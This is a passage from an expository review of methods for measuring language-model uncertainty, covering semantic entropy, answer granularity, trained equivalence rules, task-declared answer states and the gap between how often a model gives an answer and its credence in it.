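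The unsampled probability probably accounts for much of the improvement here too. For Llama 2 7B, it alone had a higher AUROC than the full method on two of the four question sets, although it did clearly worse on Natural Questions for Falcon. It is most useful when all five answers agree, because semantic entropy is then zero whether the answer is right or wrong. When asked who created the detective Sergeant Cuff, Falcon answered Charles Dickens instead of Wilkie Collins, with a semantic entropy of zero. Unsampled answers had a probability of 0.20, which raised the new score to 0.47 bits. The new score was 0.28 bits for a question that Falcon answered correctly, also with a semantic entropy of zero.

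The paper's ablation study, which changes one part of a method to see how much it matters, compares entropy formulas. It doesn't test the method without one-way entailment, so the experiments don't show whether that part helps.

A drawback of using the unsampled probability is that it includes new wordings of answers already in the sample. Suppose a model always names George VI, but in so many ways that five sampled wordings cover only 0.4 of its probability. The method assigns the other 0.6 to the set of "George VI" and "anyone else" and splits it equally between them, which gives an entropy of 0.88 bits, all of it from doubt about wording. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues restrict the method to short answers because long ones have such low probabilities that nearly all the probability would count as unsampled. If they corrected for length, the probabilities would no longer add up to 1.

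### Which Elizabeth, and how many?

Several queens share the name "queen elizabeth", and readers usually know which one a speaker means. The name has no troublesome borderline cases, although the paper describes its meaning as vague. In a question about a twentieth-century composer, most readers would think of Elizabeth II. The two Elizabeth answers then mean the same thing, and merging them lowers the entropy in case 1 from 1.83 to 1.60 bits. The name could even refer to someone at the right coronation. George VI's wife, also a Queen Elizabeth, was crowned with him in 1937, so "George VI" and "Queen Elizabeth" need not conflict.

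Dividing the mass equally is also arbitrary, because the number of possibilities in a set depends on which other answers the model gave. If a sample contains "1879" and "March 1879", the set for "1879" has two members, March and the rest of the year, and March gets half of its mass. If the sample also contains "14 March 1879", the set has three members (that day, the rest of March and the rest of the year), and March gets two thirds. Dividing the mass equally among the days of the year would give March about 8%.

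For the three answers about Einstein, the method gives an entropy of 1.00 nats, compared with 1.03 for semantic entropy. The method therefore still rates the model as uncertain, even though the model's answers don't conflict.

Evidence theory has a better tool for this problem, which requires no sharing out. The belief in a claim is the total mass of the sets that lie wholly inside it. Its plausibility is the total mass of the sets that overlap it at all. For Einstein's birth they are:

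| Claim | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Born in 1879 | 1 | 1 |
| Born in March 1879 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Born on 14 March 1879 | 0.2 | 1 |

Belief never falls when the claim becomes broader, as the rule about probabilities requires. Belief and plausibility together also distinguish answers that omit the month from answers that give a different one. If the "1879" answers had been "June 1879", the belief in March would still be 0.5, but its plausibility would drop from 1 to 0.5. A single entropy value can't show this difference. Belief may still understate the model's knowledge, because a model that outputs "1879" may have left out a month it could have given.

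### Being right and being informative

People also have to choose how much detail to give. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) describe this choice as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, because coarse estimates are more likely to be right but tell the listener less. In one of their studies, also described in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), people compared two estimates of how many members the United Nations had in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". The participants knew that the true number was 159, yet 90% preferred the first estimate, which was wrong.

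Yaniv and Foster explain this by measuring an error relative to the precision that the speaker claimed. If t is the true value, m the middle of the interval and g its width, the relative error is |t − m| / g. This is 1.4 for "140–150" and 0.06 for "50–300", so the wide interval wins on accuracy. The listener also pays a price for width, and the two costs add up. In a simple version, the total cost is

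|t − m| / g + α ln g

where α is the weight the listener gives to informativeness. The narrow interval has the lower cost whenever α is above about 0.42.

Speakers seem to share this preference. Yaniv and Foster asked 43 students for intervals that they were 95% sure contained the answer, but only 43% of the intervals did. The typical student would have had to make the intervals 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Overconfidence may explain part of this, but students asked only for estimates they felt comfortable with chose intervals of about the same width. A listener can therefore use an interval's width to judge roughly how large an error to expect, but it is a poor guide to the speaker's probability of being right.

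Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) proposed that people give the most precise answer that passes a minimum level of confidence. When participants could choose between a narrow and a wide interval, this rule accounted for about 90% of their choices, and higher payments for precise answers lowered the confidence they required. But under this rule, people who know very little would have to give absurdly wide answers, such as "between 1880 and 1970" for the release of Disney's "Snow White". Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, found that people often avoid such answers by giving more precise ones that fall below their minimum confidence. If "don't know" is available, they may choose that instead.

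Guesses show a similar pattern. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) argue in *Good Guesses* that people who guess trade accuracy against informativeness. Dorst (2022) points out in a blog post about the paper, also titled *Good Guesses*, that someone guessing where a student will go could sensibly say either "Yale" or the safer "Yale, Harvard, or Stanford". Skipper argues in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs* that Dorst and Mandelkern's account of this tradeoff violates some plausible constraints on good guesses, and offers another.

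### Giving credit for the year

Tests for language models long ignored this trade, because they usually accepted answers at only one level of detail. Yona and colleagues changed this in 2024 with GRANOLA, a way of marking answers against a list that runs from fine to coarse. For the question of where the actress Fiona Lewis was born, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. An answer is accurate if it matches any item. Its informativeness is

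exp(−λ (i − 1))

where i is the position of the first match and λ sets how quickly coarser answers lose value. A language model wrote the lists for 12,452 questions with the help of a public database. In a check of 1% of the questions, every answer was correct, though a few were trivial, such as "a music label" when the question asked for a music label.

Yona and colleagues also proposed DRAG (decoding with response aggregation), a way to produce coarser answers. It samples several answers and prompts a language model to output what they have in common, or "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. For Mark Bils, this turns three wrong dates into "1958", which is correct.

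With ordinary decoding, giving credit for coarse answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 models by only about 5 percentage points, because the models rarely gave coarse answers. With DRAG, the gain was nearly 20 points. For the medium-sized model, DRAG and methods that let the model decline to answer both reduced wrong answers from 50% to between 35% and 37%. But with DRAG the model declined only 7% of the questions, compared with up to 20% with the other methods.

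Some of the coarse answers may be guesses. Yona and colleagues note that a model could guess "Russia" as a birthplace from a Russian-sounding name, whereas guessing the city would be much harder. High confidence in a broad claim may therefore reflect how easy the claim is to guess rather than any information the model has about the person.

Similarity scores would not have revealed the gain. BLEURT, which scores how close two texts are in meaning, rated correct but less detailed answers almost the same as wrong ones. Their average scores were 0.28 and 0.26, compared with 0.83 for answers that matched at the finest level.

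### Measuring the level of detail

GRANOLA needs a prepared list for every question. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the level of detail from the text alone, on a scale from 0 (most detailed) to 100 (least detailed). "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, "Tony Hawk was born in the United States" scores 55 and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82.

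The method uses embeddings that place general concepts near the centre of a ball and specific ones further out. It measures how far an expression lies from the centre and compares it with 999 fixed reference points. A program trained on the GRANOLA lists turns these measurements into a score, which the method then converts into a percentile among about 119,000 English nouns. For longer texts, the method averages over the people, places and things mentioned.

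Granuscore correctly ordered 89.0% of pairs from the same list and 83.8% of pairs from across the data set. Counting words did no better than chance, at 50.5% for pairs from across the data set, and the best method with ordinary embeddings reached 67.6%. Since the training and test lists come from the same source, these figures mainly show that Granuscore reproduces GRANOLA's definition of detail.

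The score averaged 66.0 for wrong answers from several open-weight models, 69.6 for right answers and 72.5 when the models declined to answer. Wrong answers were slightly more detailed, but the questions that models got wrong also had much more detailed reference answers, averaging 45.8 compared with 59.4, so harder questions may account for the difference. The gap in detail between a model's answer and the reference answer predicted failure only modestly, with an AUROC of 0.62.

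A score like this can't replace an entailment test. "Paris" and "Madrid" may be equally detailed but conflict, and "March 1879" is more detailed than "1879" but agrees with it. Ellinger and colleagues also distinguish the level of detail they measure from the total amount of information in a sentence. "The skateboarder won the competition and set a new record" adds information to "The skateboarder won the competition", but it refers to the skateboarder and the competition at the same level of detail.

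### Training a model to stop at the year

DRAG has to sample many answers to every question. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, November 2026) showed that models can learn to give the coarser answer directly. Ellinger and Groh asked each model 20 times for the dates and places of birth and death of well-known people. The training target was the finest value that at least 16 of the 20 responses supported. For example, if the responses gave different days in 1879, the target was "1879". If at least 16 responses were usable but no value had enough support, the target was "I don't know". The targets depended only on whether the model's answers were consistent, not on whether they were correct.

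A second part of the training data came from GRANOLA. For this part, the researchers gave the model a correct answer and 20 false ones at each level of detail. They then chose the most detailed level for which the model consistently preferred the correct answer at that level and at every broader one.

To score the results, Ellinger and Groh measure how much an answer narrows down the possibilities:

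G = ln(Ω₀ / Ω) / ln(Ω₀ / Ω*)

For dates, Ω₀ is a starting range of 1,000 years, Ω is the range the answer leaves open, and Ω* is one day. A correct day scores 1, a month 0.73, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. A wrong answer scores −1 at any level, and no answer scores 0. The table gives the average scores for dates, multiplied by 100. "Best fixed level" means cutting every answer from the untrained model down to the one level, such as the year, that turned out to give the highest score.

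| Model | Before training | Best fixed level | DRAG | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 | 3.4 | −35.8 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 15.0 | −32.6 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 29.3 | 36.1 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 29.9 | 20.0 | 15.5 |

Training raised all four models' scores on dates. Even so, the smallest model did no better than if it had always given the century, and the largest, Gemma, would have done much better by always giving the year. On places, training improved the three smaller models but slightly lowered Gemma's score. The results also depend on the penalty for mistakes. If wrong answers scored 0 instead of −1, training would have lowered all four models' scores on places.

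The models did learn to relate detail to confidence. On three other question sets, all four models were more likely to make an answer less specific when their original confidence was low. On kinds of GRANOLA questions absent from training, accuracy rose by 11 to 33 percentage points. But Gemma often replaced "I don't know" with a wrong answer, and its original responses ranked higher under a rule that puts correct answers first, no answer second, and wrong answers last.

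The scoring formula shows a weakness in the 16-out-of-20 rule. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p(1 + G) − 1, which is better than giving no answer only if p is above 1 / (1 + G). This threshold is 0.50 for a day, 0.65 for a year and 0.85 for a century, so a model that is 80% sure of the century should not answer. If the model is 75% sure of the day and 90% sure of the year, the rule would select the year, even though its expected score is only 0.39, compared with 0.50 for the day. These figures assume that agreement among the responses equals the probability of being right, which is often false. For instance, all 20 of Gemma's responses put the chemist Harold Urey's birth in 1898, but he was born in 1893. "The 1890s" would have been right, but the unanimous responses gave no reason to choose this less precise answer.

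Other researchers adjust detail claim by claim in longer texts. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, make uncertain claims less specific, using a threshold to balance detail against reliability. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, look for the most precise wording that the evidence supports. They warn that a weak system could seem trustworthy by being vague, and they report both how much detail remains and how much of the text is supported.

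### When the model chooses its own level

Once a model picks the level of detail, a confidence score no longer means what it did before. Suppose a model always gives the finest answer in which its confidence is at least 0.9, and its credences about two people's dates of birth are as follows:

| Level | Einstein | A little-known painter |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Year | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Century | 1 | 0.90 |

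The model answers "14 March 1879" for Einstein and "the nineteenth century" for the painter, with a confidence of 0.90 both times. It has far more information about Einstein, but that difference now shows in the level of detail, so a user who sees only the confidence scores would miss it.

Such a model could also be perfectly calibrated and nearly useless, since it can reach any confidence by making its answers broad enough. AUROC has the opposite problem, because it can be low for a model that chooses its level of detail well. If the model broadened each answer until the chance of being right was exactly 0.9, all its answers would be equally likely to be wrong, and no score could rank them better than guessing. The AUROC would then be 0.5.

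Choosing the level of detail from the same responses used to measure confidence makes the confidence too high on average. If a model gives a particular date in 70% of its responses, at least 16 out of 20 will contain that date about 24% of the time. The date then passes an 80% threshold by luck, and the 20 responses overstate how often the model gives it. Choosing the level from one set of responses and measuring confidence on another avoids this bias.

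Even then, a confidence score should come with its level of detail. Giving a score for every level, as in the table, is better. A user who asked for the year of the painter's birth could then see that the score for the year is 0.30 and that the 0.90 is for a much easier question.

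## The same answer to the question asked

Someone who asks what year Einstein was born learns the same year from "1879" and "14 March 1879", although the two answers differ in meaning. Perhaps two answers should count as the same when they answer the user's question in the same way, rather than when they have the same meaning.

### Questions as divisions

Philosophers often represent a proposition by the possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, in which it is true. David Lewis treated a subject matter as a partition of these worlds, and *Parts and Partitions* (Humberstone, 2000) applies his theory to the problem of subtracting one claim from another. The subject matter "Einstein's year of birth" puts two worlds in the same cell if he was born in the same year in both, whatever else differs. The question "In which year was Einstein born?" divides the worlds in the same way, and a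 complete answer picks out one cell.

Let Q(a) be the set of cells that an answer a leaves open, meaning those that contain at least one world in which a is true. Then a and b are the same answer to the question if

Q(a) = Q(b)

In the earlier example, a model answered "1879" with probability 0.5, "March 1879" with probability 0.3 and "14 March 1879" with probability 0.2. How these answers group now depends on the question:

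| Question | Classes | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Which year? | All three together | 0 |
| Which month of which year? | "1879" alone, the other two together | 0.69 |
| Which day? | Each alone | 1.03 |

This relation is transitive because it requires two sets to be identical. As long as it is clear which cells each answer leaves open, no chain of small differences can link "boiling" to "warm". But the definition covers only when two answers are the same, and different answers do not always conflict. Two answers conflict if they have no open cell in common, and "1879" does not conflict with "March 1879" on any of the three questions. The formula therefore still counts an incomplete answer as a rival in the 0.69 nats.

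Some philosophers think belief itself depends on such divisions. Jago (2024), in *Belief in Truthmaker Semantics*, reports Stephen Yablo's argument that statements about what people believe and know are sensitive to subject matter. Yalcin (2018), in *Belief As Question-Sensitive*, treats belief as relative to a question, understood as a partition of the possibilities. For example, the claim that Einstein was born in 1879 entails that he was born in 1879 or sang tenor. Someone who has never thought about Einstein's voice can believe the first claim without believing the second, because the second doesn't answer any question they have considered.

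This suggests measuring a language model's confidence relative to a particular question. With the six weather answers, the choice of question matters a lot. If the user wants to know whether it rained, and we count "wet" as rain and "sunny" as no rain, the model gives 0.80 to yes and 0.10 to no, while "chilly" doesn't settle the question. If the user wants to know whether it was cold, only "cold and rainy" and "chilly" help, with a total probability of 0.25. The other 0.75 goes to answers that don't indicate whether it was cold.

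### Training a comparison rule on right and wrong answers

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, from September 2026, builds a comparison rule on this idea. It first splits meaning-level scores into two parts:

U = F(S)

The comparison rule fills in a table, S, showing how closely each pair of answers agrees. The aggregation step, F, turns that table into a single number, U. Semantic entropy and Kernel Language Entropy aggregate differently, but both usually rely on a classifier such as DeBERTa for the comparisons. According to the paper, researchers have kept improving F while most of the problems came from S.

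To show this, the researchers collected pairs of answers whose correct verdict was known. The table gives the average score from an existing comparison rule and the new one.

| Pair | Correct verdict | Existing rule | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence naming Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species*, and the same sentence with Wallace | Different | General-purpose embeddings | 0.91 | 0.45 |
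| "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and the same with "Jack Nicholson" | Different | The model's internal states | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| "Charles Darwin" and a full sentence that adds the year 1859 | Same | DeBERTa | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris" | Same | DeBERTa | 0.27 | 0.57 |

The old scores in the first two rows are cosine similarities and those in the last two are entailment probabilities, so 0.91 and 0.29 are not on the same scale. The pairs all come from the same collection of questions as the training data, which favours the new rule.

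In the third row, DeBERTa's low score is correct about entailment, because "Charles Darwin" does not entail that the book came out in 1859. The score is wrong only as a measure of whether both answers name the same author, which is what the question was about. A more accurate test of meaning would still separate the two answers.

The researchers trained the new rule without asking anyone which answers match. Llama 3.1 8B answered 3,160 questions from Natural Questions ten times each, and a larger model marked every answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. That left 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one. For each of these, the researchers drew two right answers, a and b, and a wrong answer, w. They then trained an encoder, a program that turns a question and an answer into a list of numbers, to minimise

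max(0, s(a, w) − s(a, b) + 0.2)

where s is the similarity of two answers. The penalty disappears once the right answers are closer to each other than a is to w, by a margin of at least 0.2.

Wrong answers to a question usually share the correct answer's topic and much of its wording, so the encoder has to rely on the part that differs. When the researchers took the wrong answers from other questions instead, the average AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.705. In a separate check of 232 correct answers, 72% had their highest-weighted token inside the part that gave the answer. A token picked at random was there 3.9% of the time.

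The main test covered six models, three of which also took images, with three question sets for each. The researchers put the new rule into seven existing scores and compared each with its original version on all 18 combinations of model and question set. The rule raised the AUROC in 120 of the 126 comparisons. The average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73. The best score with the new rule reached 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best original. Comparing the answers to each question also took about 0.03 seconds instead of more than a second, because the encoder processes each answer once instead of every pair.

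Part of this gain comes from a weak starting point. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 in the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, but here it started at 0.61. On one question set, WebQuestions, it was no better than guessing. The prompts set no limit on length, so the answers contained additional facts, and strict entailment counts each one as a difference. Farquhar and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 to compare one-sentence answers, while the new study's main comparison doesn't use a general-purpose model for this.

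The question also contributes surprisingly little. When the researchers removed it from both training and testing, the average AUROC fell only from 0.759 to 0.742. Most of the test questions probably ask for a single name, place or date, which an encoder can pick out of an answer without seeing the question. A harder test would use pairs such as "1879" and "March 1879", which are the same answer to one question and different answers to another.

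To form classes, the researchers treated two answers as the same if their similarity was above 0.5. When they raised this cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7, the AUROC of the version that counts answers rose from 0.656 to 0.751. Yet at 0.7, the average pair in the last row of the table would be in separate classes, although both give the answer "Paris".

### When there is more than one right answer

The training method assumes that all right answers to a question belong to one class. If someone asks for any continent, "Africa" and "Asia" are both right, but whether the encoder groups them depends on which answers the reference lists. If it lists both, the encoder learns to treat them as the same answer, but if it lists only "Africa", then "Asia" counts as wrong and the encoder learns to keep them apart.

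Natural Questions contains questions like this. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) tested on it but kept only the questions that AmbigQA labels as having a single answer. The factual-equivalence researchers trained on an entire portion of the dataset and describe no such filter.

One possible defense of the assumption is that someone who asks for any continent is equally happy with either. Linguists call these "mention-some" questions, and another example is "Where can I buy a newspaper?" Under the definition with cells, "at the station" and "at the kiosk" are different answers because they rule out different possibilities. Under the training assumption, they are the same if both places sell newspapers. This probably gives the more useful score, since a model that alternates between two good suggestions is unlikely to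 mislead anyone. But the encoder has no list of right answers for a new question, so it would need information about which places sell newspapers to group the two correctly.

Answers at different levels of detail cause a stranger problem. Suppose the reference for Einstein's birth is "14 March 1879" and the marking model also accepts "1879". The encoder then learns that "1879" is the same answer as "14 March 1879" but not the same as the incorrect "12 March 1879". Both dates fall in 1879, so only someone who knows Einstein's birthday could tell the two pairs apart. If the reference is just "1879", the marking model may accept both dates, and the encoder then learns to treat two contradictory dates as the same answer, which is right only if the question asked for the year.

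The researchers argue that their encoder learns equivalence rather than truth, because they use right and wrong labels only to build the training examples. As evidence, they report a similarity of 0.98 between "The capital of France is Madrid" and "Madrid is the capital of France", about the same as for the corresponding sentences about Paris. This is only one pair of each kind, and the sentences in each pair contain the same words, so even an untrained encoder would probably rate them as very similar. A more convincing test would pair a bare "Madrid" with a long sentence that names Madrid and adds other facts.

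The gains in 120 of 126 comparisons suggest that troublesome questions were too rare to spoil the training. But a model marked the test answers against references, as in training. The researchers used a different marking model for each, which guards against the quirks of any one model. This does not help if the references in both data sets omit right answers or stop at an arbitrary level of detail.

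### Standards set by example

Many researchers describe the standard to a general-purpose model in a prompt instead of training an encoder. Eikema and colleagues, who train models to add phrases such as "possibly" that match how consistent their answers are, did this to check whether the training also changed the answers, which they wanted to stay the same. For each question, they pooled 20 answers from before the training with 20 from after it, and had a model sort all 40 into classes.

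Their prompt asks whether two answers mean the same thing, given the question, and includes four worked examples:

| Question | Answers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| LeBron James's profession | "professional basketball player", "basketball player" | Equivalent |
| Barack Obama's birthplace | "Honolulu", "Hawaii" | Not equivalent |
| Whom Hillary Clinton married | Bill Clinton, once with an expression of doubt and once without | Equivalent |
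| Manchester United's top scorer | "David Beckham", advice to search Google | Not equivalent |

In each of the first two pairs, one answer is more specific than the other. Every professional basketball player is a basketball player, and everyone born in Honolulu was born in Hawaii. Without the questions, requiring mutual entailment would separate both pairs, and requiring entailment in only one direction would merge both. The prompt merges one pair and separates the other without explanation.

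There is a good reason for these verdicts. In reply to a question about someone's profession, "basketball player" already implies that they play professionally, so the two answers leave the same possibilities open. "Hawaii" does not imply "Honolulu". But a model given only the verdicts could learn a different rule, such as that differences between places matter and differences between job descriptions don't. Both rules fit the examples, but they give different results for "guitarist" and "jazz guitarist". The Obama verdict also depends on why the user is asking. For someone checking whether Obama was born in the United States, "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" are the same answer.

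Eikema and colleagues compared the model's classes with their own hand-sorted classes for ten questions. The two sortings agreed on 96% of answer pairs, but when most answers differ, even careless sortings will agree on most pairs. The adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Eikema and colleagues take these results to support the procedure, but an index of 0.48 suggests that the model and the people often grouped the answers differently.

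### Declaring the answers in advance

An application with a fixed purpose can list the possible answers beforehand. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, calls these answers "states". In one example, a model assesses patients, and the states are "urgent", "routine" and "insufficient information". A fixed table assigns each phrase to a state, or to a remainder if it fits none of them.

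| Phrase | Probability | State |
|---|---|---|
| "urgent review" | 0.45 | Urgent |
| "immediate escalation" | 0.15 | Urgent |
| "routine follow-up" | 0.25 | Routine |
| "insufficient information" | 0.10 | Insufficient information |
| Anything else | 0.05 | Remainder |

The probabilities of the three states add up to 0.95. Dividing each by this total gives 0.63 for urgent, 0.26 for routine and 0.11 for insufficient information. The last step, calibration, adjusts these figures using other cases whose correct probabilities are known.

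"Urgent review" and "immediate escalation" are at most near-synonyms, since a doctor can review a patient urgently without passing the case to a senior colleague. Whether the difference matters depends on how the hospital treats the two requests. With declared states, somebody has to decide whether it matters before seeing the answers, and anyone can inspect that decision afterwards. Dixon acknowledges that another table might be just as defensible and give different probabilities.

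The remainder serves as a warning. Suppose errors in sorting phrases and calculating their probabilities add up to e, and the declared states have a total probability of at least m. As long as e is smaller than m, the errors in the state probabilities before calibration add up to at most

2e / m

With e = 0.03, this limit is 0.075 if the states cover 0.8 of the probability, but 0.30 if they cover only 0.2. The probabilities of the listed answers can look precise but be badly wrong when the list omits most of what a model would write.

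But a good list is not enough for good confidence scores. In one of Dixon's experiments, two OpenAI models had to reply with one of three codes, so there was no variation in wording to remove, and the correct probabilities were known exactly. The correlation between the entropy of the models' probabilities and the entropy of the correct ones was about zero before calibration and 0.74 after. Averaging over repeated measurements removed less than 2% of the squared error. Repetition also can't reveal a mistake in the table, because the same phrase goes to the same wrong state every time.

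A second paper, Dixon (2026), in *Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus*, considers what happens when new information arrives. It defines equivalence relative to a task and says the result is "not a universal partition of language", so a division that suits one task may be too coarse for the next. Suppose two market reports both lead to probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a favourable, mixed and unfavourable outlook. The first report is optimistic because inflation is falling, and the second because company earnings are rising. News that inflation has unexpectedly risen should change the first assessment much more than the second, but someone who has kept only the three numbers cannot tell the reports apart. If the probability of a favourable outlook should become 0.8 in one case and 0.3 in the other, any single updated figure will be off by at least 0.25 for one of them.

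"Drizzly" and "rainy" are the same answer for a user who asks whether it rained. If the user then asks whether the river is likely to flood, the difference matters, and software that has merged the two answers can't recover it.

Even with declared states, a score can still depend on the wording of the prompt. Dixon presented the same evidence in two ways, keeping "unsure" as a possible answer, and measured how far the resulting probabilities differed. The largest difference was 0.134, above the preset limit of 0.10. Calibrating each version of the prompt separately reduced it to 0.011. This worked for two known prompts, but chatbot users can phrase a question however they like.

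### Who sets the division

A hospital knows what it will do with an urgent case, but a general chatbot rarely has information about why someone is asking. The question "When was Einstein born?" could come from someone who needs only the decade for a timeline or from someone who needs the day and month to plan a party on his birthday. In most current research, the people who wrote the reference answers or the examples in a prompt decide which answers count as the same, and they know nothing about the user.

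The question can also be vague. "Was the soup hot?" divides the possibilities into those in which the soup was hot and those in which it was not, with no exact boundary between them. The answer "50 degrees" is precise, yet it may be unclear whether that counts as hot. Comparing answers relative to a question therefore does not remove vagueness when the question contains a vague word.

One reply is that the intended use of an answer determines which differences between answers matter. People need a confidence score only because they intend to act on the answer or decide whether to show it to someone else.

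In the soup example, the model answered "boiling", "hot" and "warm" with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A parent feeding a toddler should wait if the soup is boiling or hot and can serve it if it is warm, so the probabilities are 0.6 for waiting and 0.4 for serving. A cook who wants to know whether the soup is boiling groups "hot" with "warm" instead, which gives 0.4 for yes and 0.6 for no. The user's purpose decides the grouping here, rather than the order of the answers. Both groupings have an entropy of 0.67 nats, so neither the parent nor the cook could tell from the entropy alone what the model was unsure about.

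The reply is convincing when the use is known, although a purpose doesn't set a precise cutoff either. There is no exact temperature at which soup becomes too hot for a toddler, but a parent has a reason to put the line in one place rather than another, and can put it lower to be safe. A comparison rule based only on the word "hot" gives no reason to choose one cutoff over another.

It is harder to apply when the software has to produce a score before anyone has said what the answer is for. The software could ask the user, for example, whether they need the exact date. It could also keep the sampled answers and sort them only when the use becomes clear. Keeping the detail is safer, because the software can add up the probabilities of days to get the probability of a year, but it can't divide a year's probability among its days without further information. If the model answered only "1879"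 and the user turns out to need the day, the software has to ask the model the more specific question.

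## How often a model says something and how strongly it believes it

Even when the software sorts every answer into the right meaning class for the user's needs, the probability of a class is only the chance that the model will give an answer from it. Semantic entropy treats this chance as the model's confidence that the answer is true, but the chance can be higher or lower than that confidence.

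Suppose someone asks for a prime number below 10, and a model answers 2, 3, 5 or 7 with equal probability. The semantic entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, the highest value for four classes, yet the model may have no doubt that all four numbers are prime. Another model always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, so its semantic entropy is zero even though the answer is wrong.

How often a model gives an answer can therefore differ both from its credence in that answer and from the answer's chance of being right. The first model answers "7" a quarter of the time, although its credence that 7 is prime may be 1. The second always answers "Sydney", and its credence in that answer may well be high, but the answer is wrong.

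### Several right answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) tested the idea that a model repeats an answer it knows and invents a variety of answers when it doesn't know. The researchers sampled 200 answers to each question and calculated the entropy over strings. Entropy predicted mistakes to some extent, but larger models often wrote several different correct solutions to the same programming problem, which raised the entropy even though the answers were right. The paper concludes that entropy is not a robust sign of whether a model knows the answer, especially as models get larger.

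Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, make the same objection to semantic entropy. They use the question "What is a date?", which could be about a fruit, a day or a romantic meeting. They have a judge, usually another language model, decide whether each sampled answer is adequate, rather than comparing the answers with one another. Their score, PROBAR, is the share of sampled answers judged adequate. A model whose answers vary between the fruit, the day and the meeting scores 1 despite its high semantic entropy, while a model that repeats the same nonsense answer scores 0.

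Ilia and Aziz tested PROBAR on Meta's OPT models, with ten samples per question. On questions about a given passage, it predicted mistakes at least as well as semantic entropy, and usually better, whether or not the question was ambiguous. On 50 ambiguous questions, it beat a version of semantic entropy in which people sorted the answers by hand, so a better rule for comparing answers would not have made semantic entropy match it. On ambiguous trivia questions, PROBAR did better than semantic entropy for all but one of the models.

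Part of this advantage probably comes from the judge, which was a newer model than the ones it judged. PROBAR may also have been compared with a weakened version of semantic entropy. Ilia and Aziz divided each semantic entropy value by its maximum for the number of classes found, because the raw values gave misleading results. This division gives an even split between two answers the same uncertainty score as ten different answers.

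PROBAR is best read as an estimate of how often the judge will mark a model's answers correct, not as the model's own credence. A model that always answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia scores 1 if the judge makes the same mistake.

### Why entropy works on trivia

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why semantic entropy does well on ordinary trivia questions. They compare the model's distribution over meaning classes, p, with a "true" distribution of answers, p*, and split the total uncertainty into two parts:

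−Σ p*(c) ln p(c) = H(p*) + Σ p*(c) ln( p*(c) / p(c) )

The first part, H(p*), is the entropy of the true distribution. It comes from the question, so no amount of knowledge would remove it. The second part, which they call epistemic uncertainty, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. If a question has only one right answer, H(p*) is zero and the epistemic uncertainty is −ln p(right answer).

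In that case, high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty, because when probability is spread widely across the classes, none of them, including the right one, can have a high probability. With two classes and an entropy of 0.5 nats, neither class can have a probability above 0.80, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least −ln 0.80, or 0.22.

Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on how good the model is in general. Suppose a model's epistemic uncertainty averages 0.3 nats over all questions, and its entropy is below 0.33 nats on 80% of them. A theorem in the paper implies that the model gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.9 on at least 84% of these low-entropy questions. The rest can include confident mistakes such as "Sydney".

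Neither guarantee holds when a question has several right answers. If a model and p* both give each of the four primes a probability of 0.25, the model's epistemic uncertainty is zero. If the question had asked for the smallest prime, the same model probabilities would give an epistemic uncertainty of 1.39. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any output distribution p over K classes, one true distribution makes the epistemic uncertainty zero (the one identical to p) and another makes it at least ln K (the one that puts all its probability on the model's least probable class). A formula that uses only the model's answer probabilities gives the same result in both cases.

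To test this, the researchers needed questions with known answer distributions, so they took two existing sets of questions with several right answers and counted how often English Wikipedia supports each answer. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they counted 188 mentions for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The new sets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, contain 468 and 2,553 questions. The table shows how often each method correctly ranked two questions by epistemic uncertainty, with ranges covering six models. Random guessing would score 0.5.

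| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Simple classifier reading the model's internal states | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

On the most ambiguous questions, several methods did worse than guessing. A method designed for questions with several answers did no better than semantic entropy overall.

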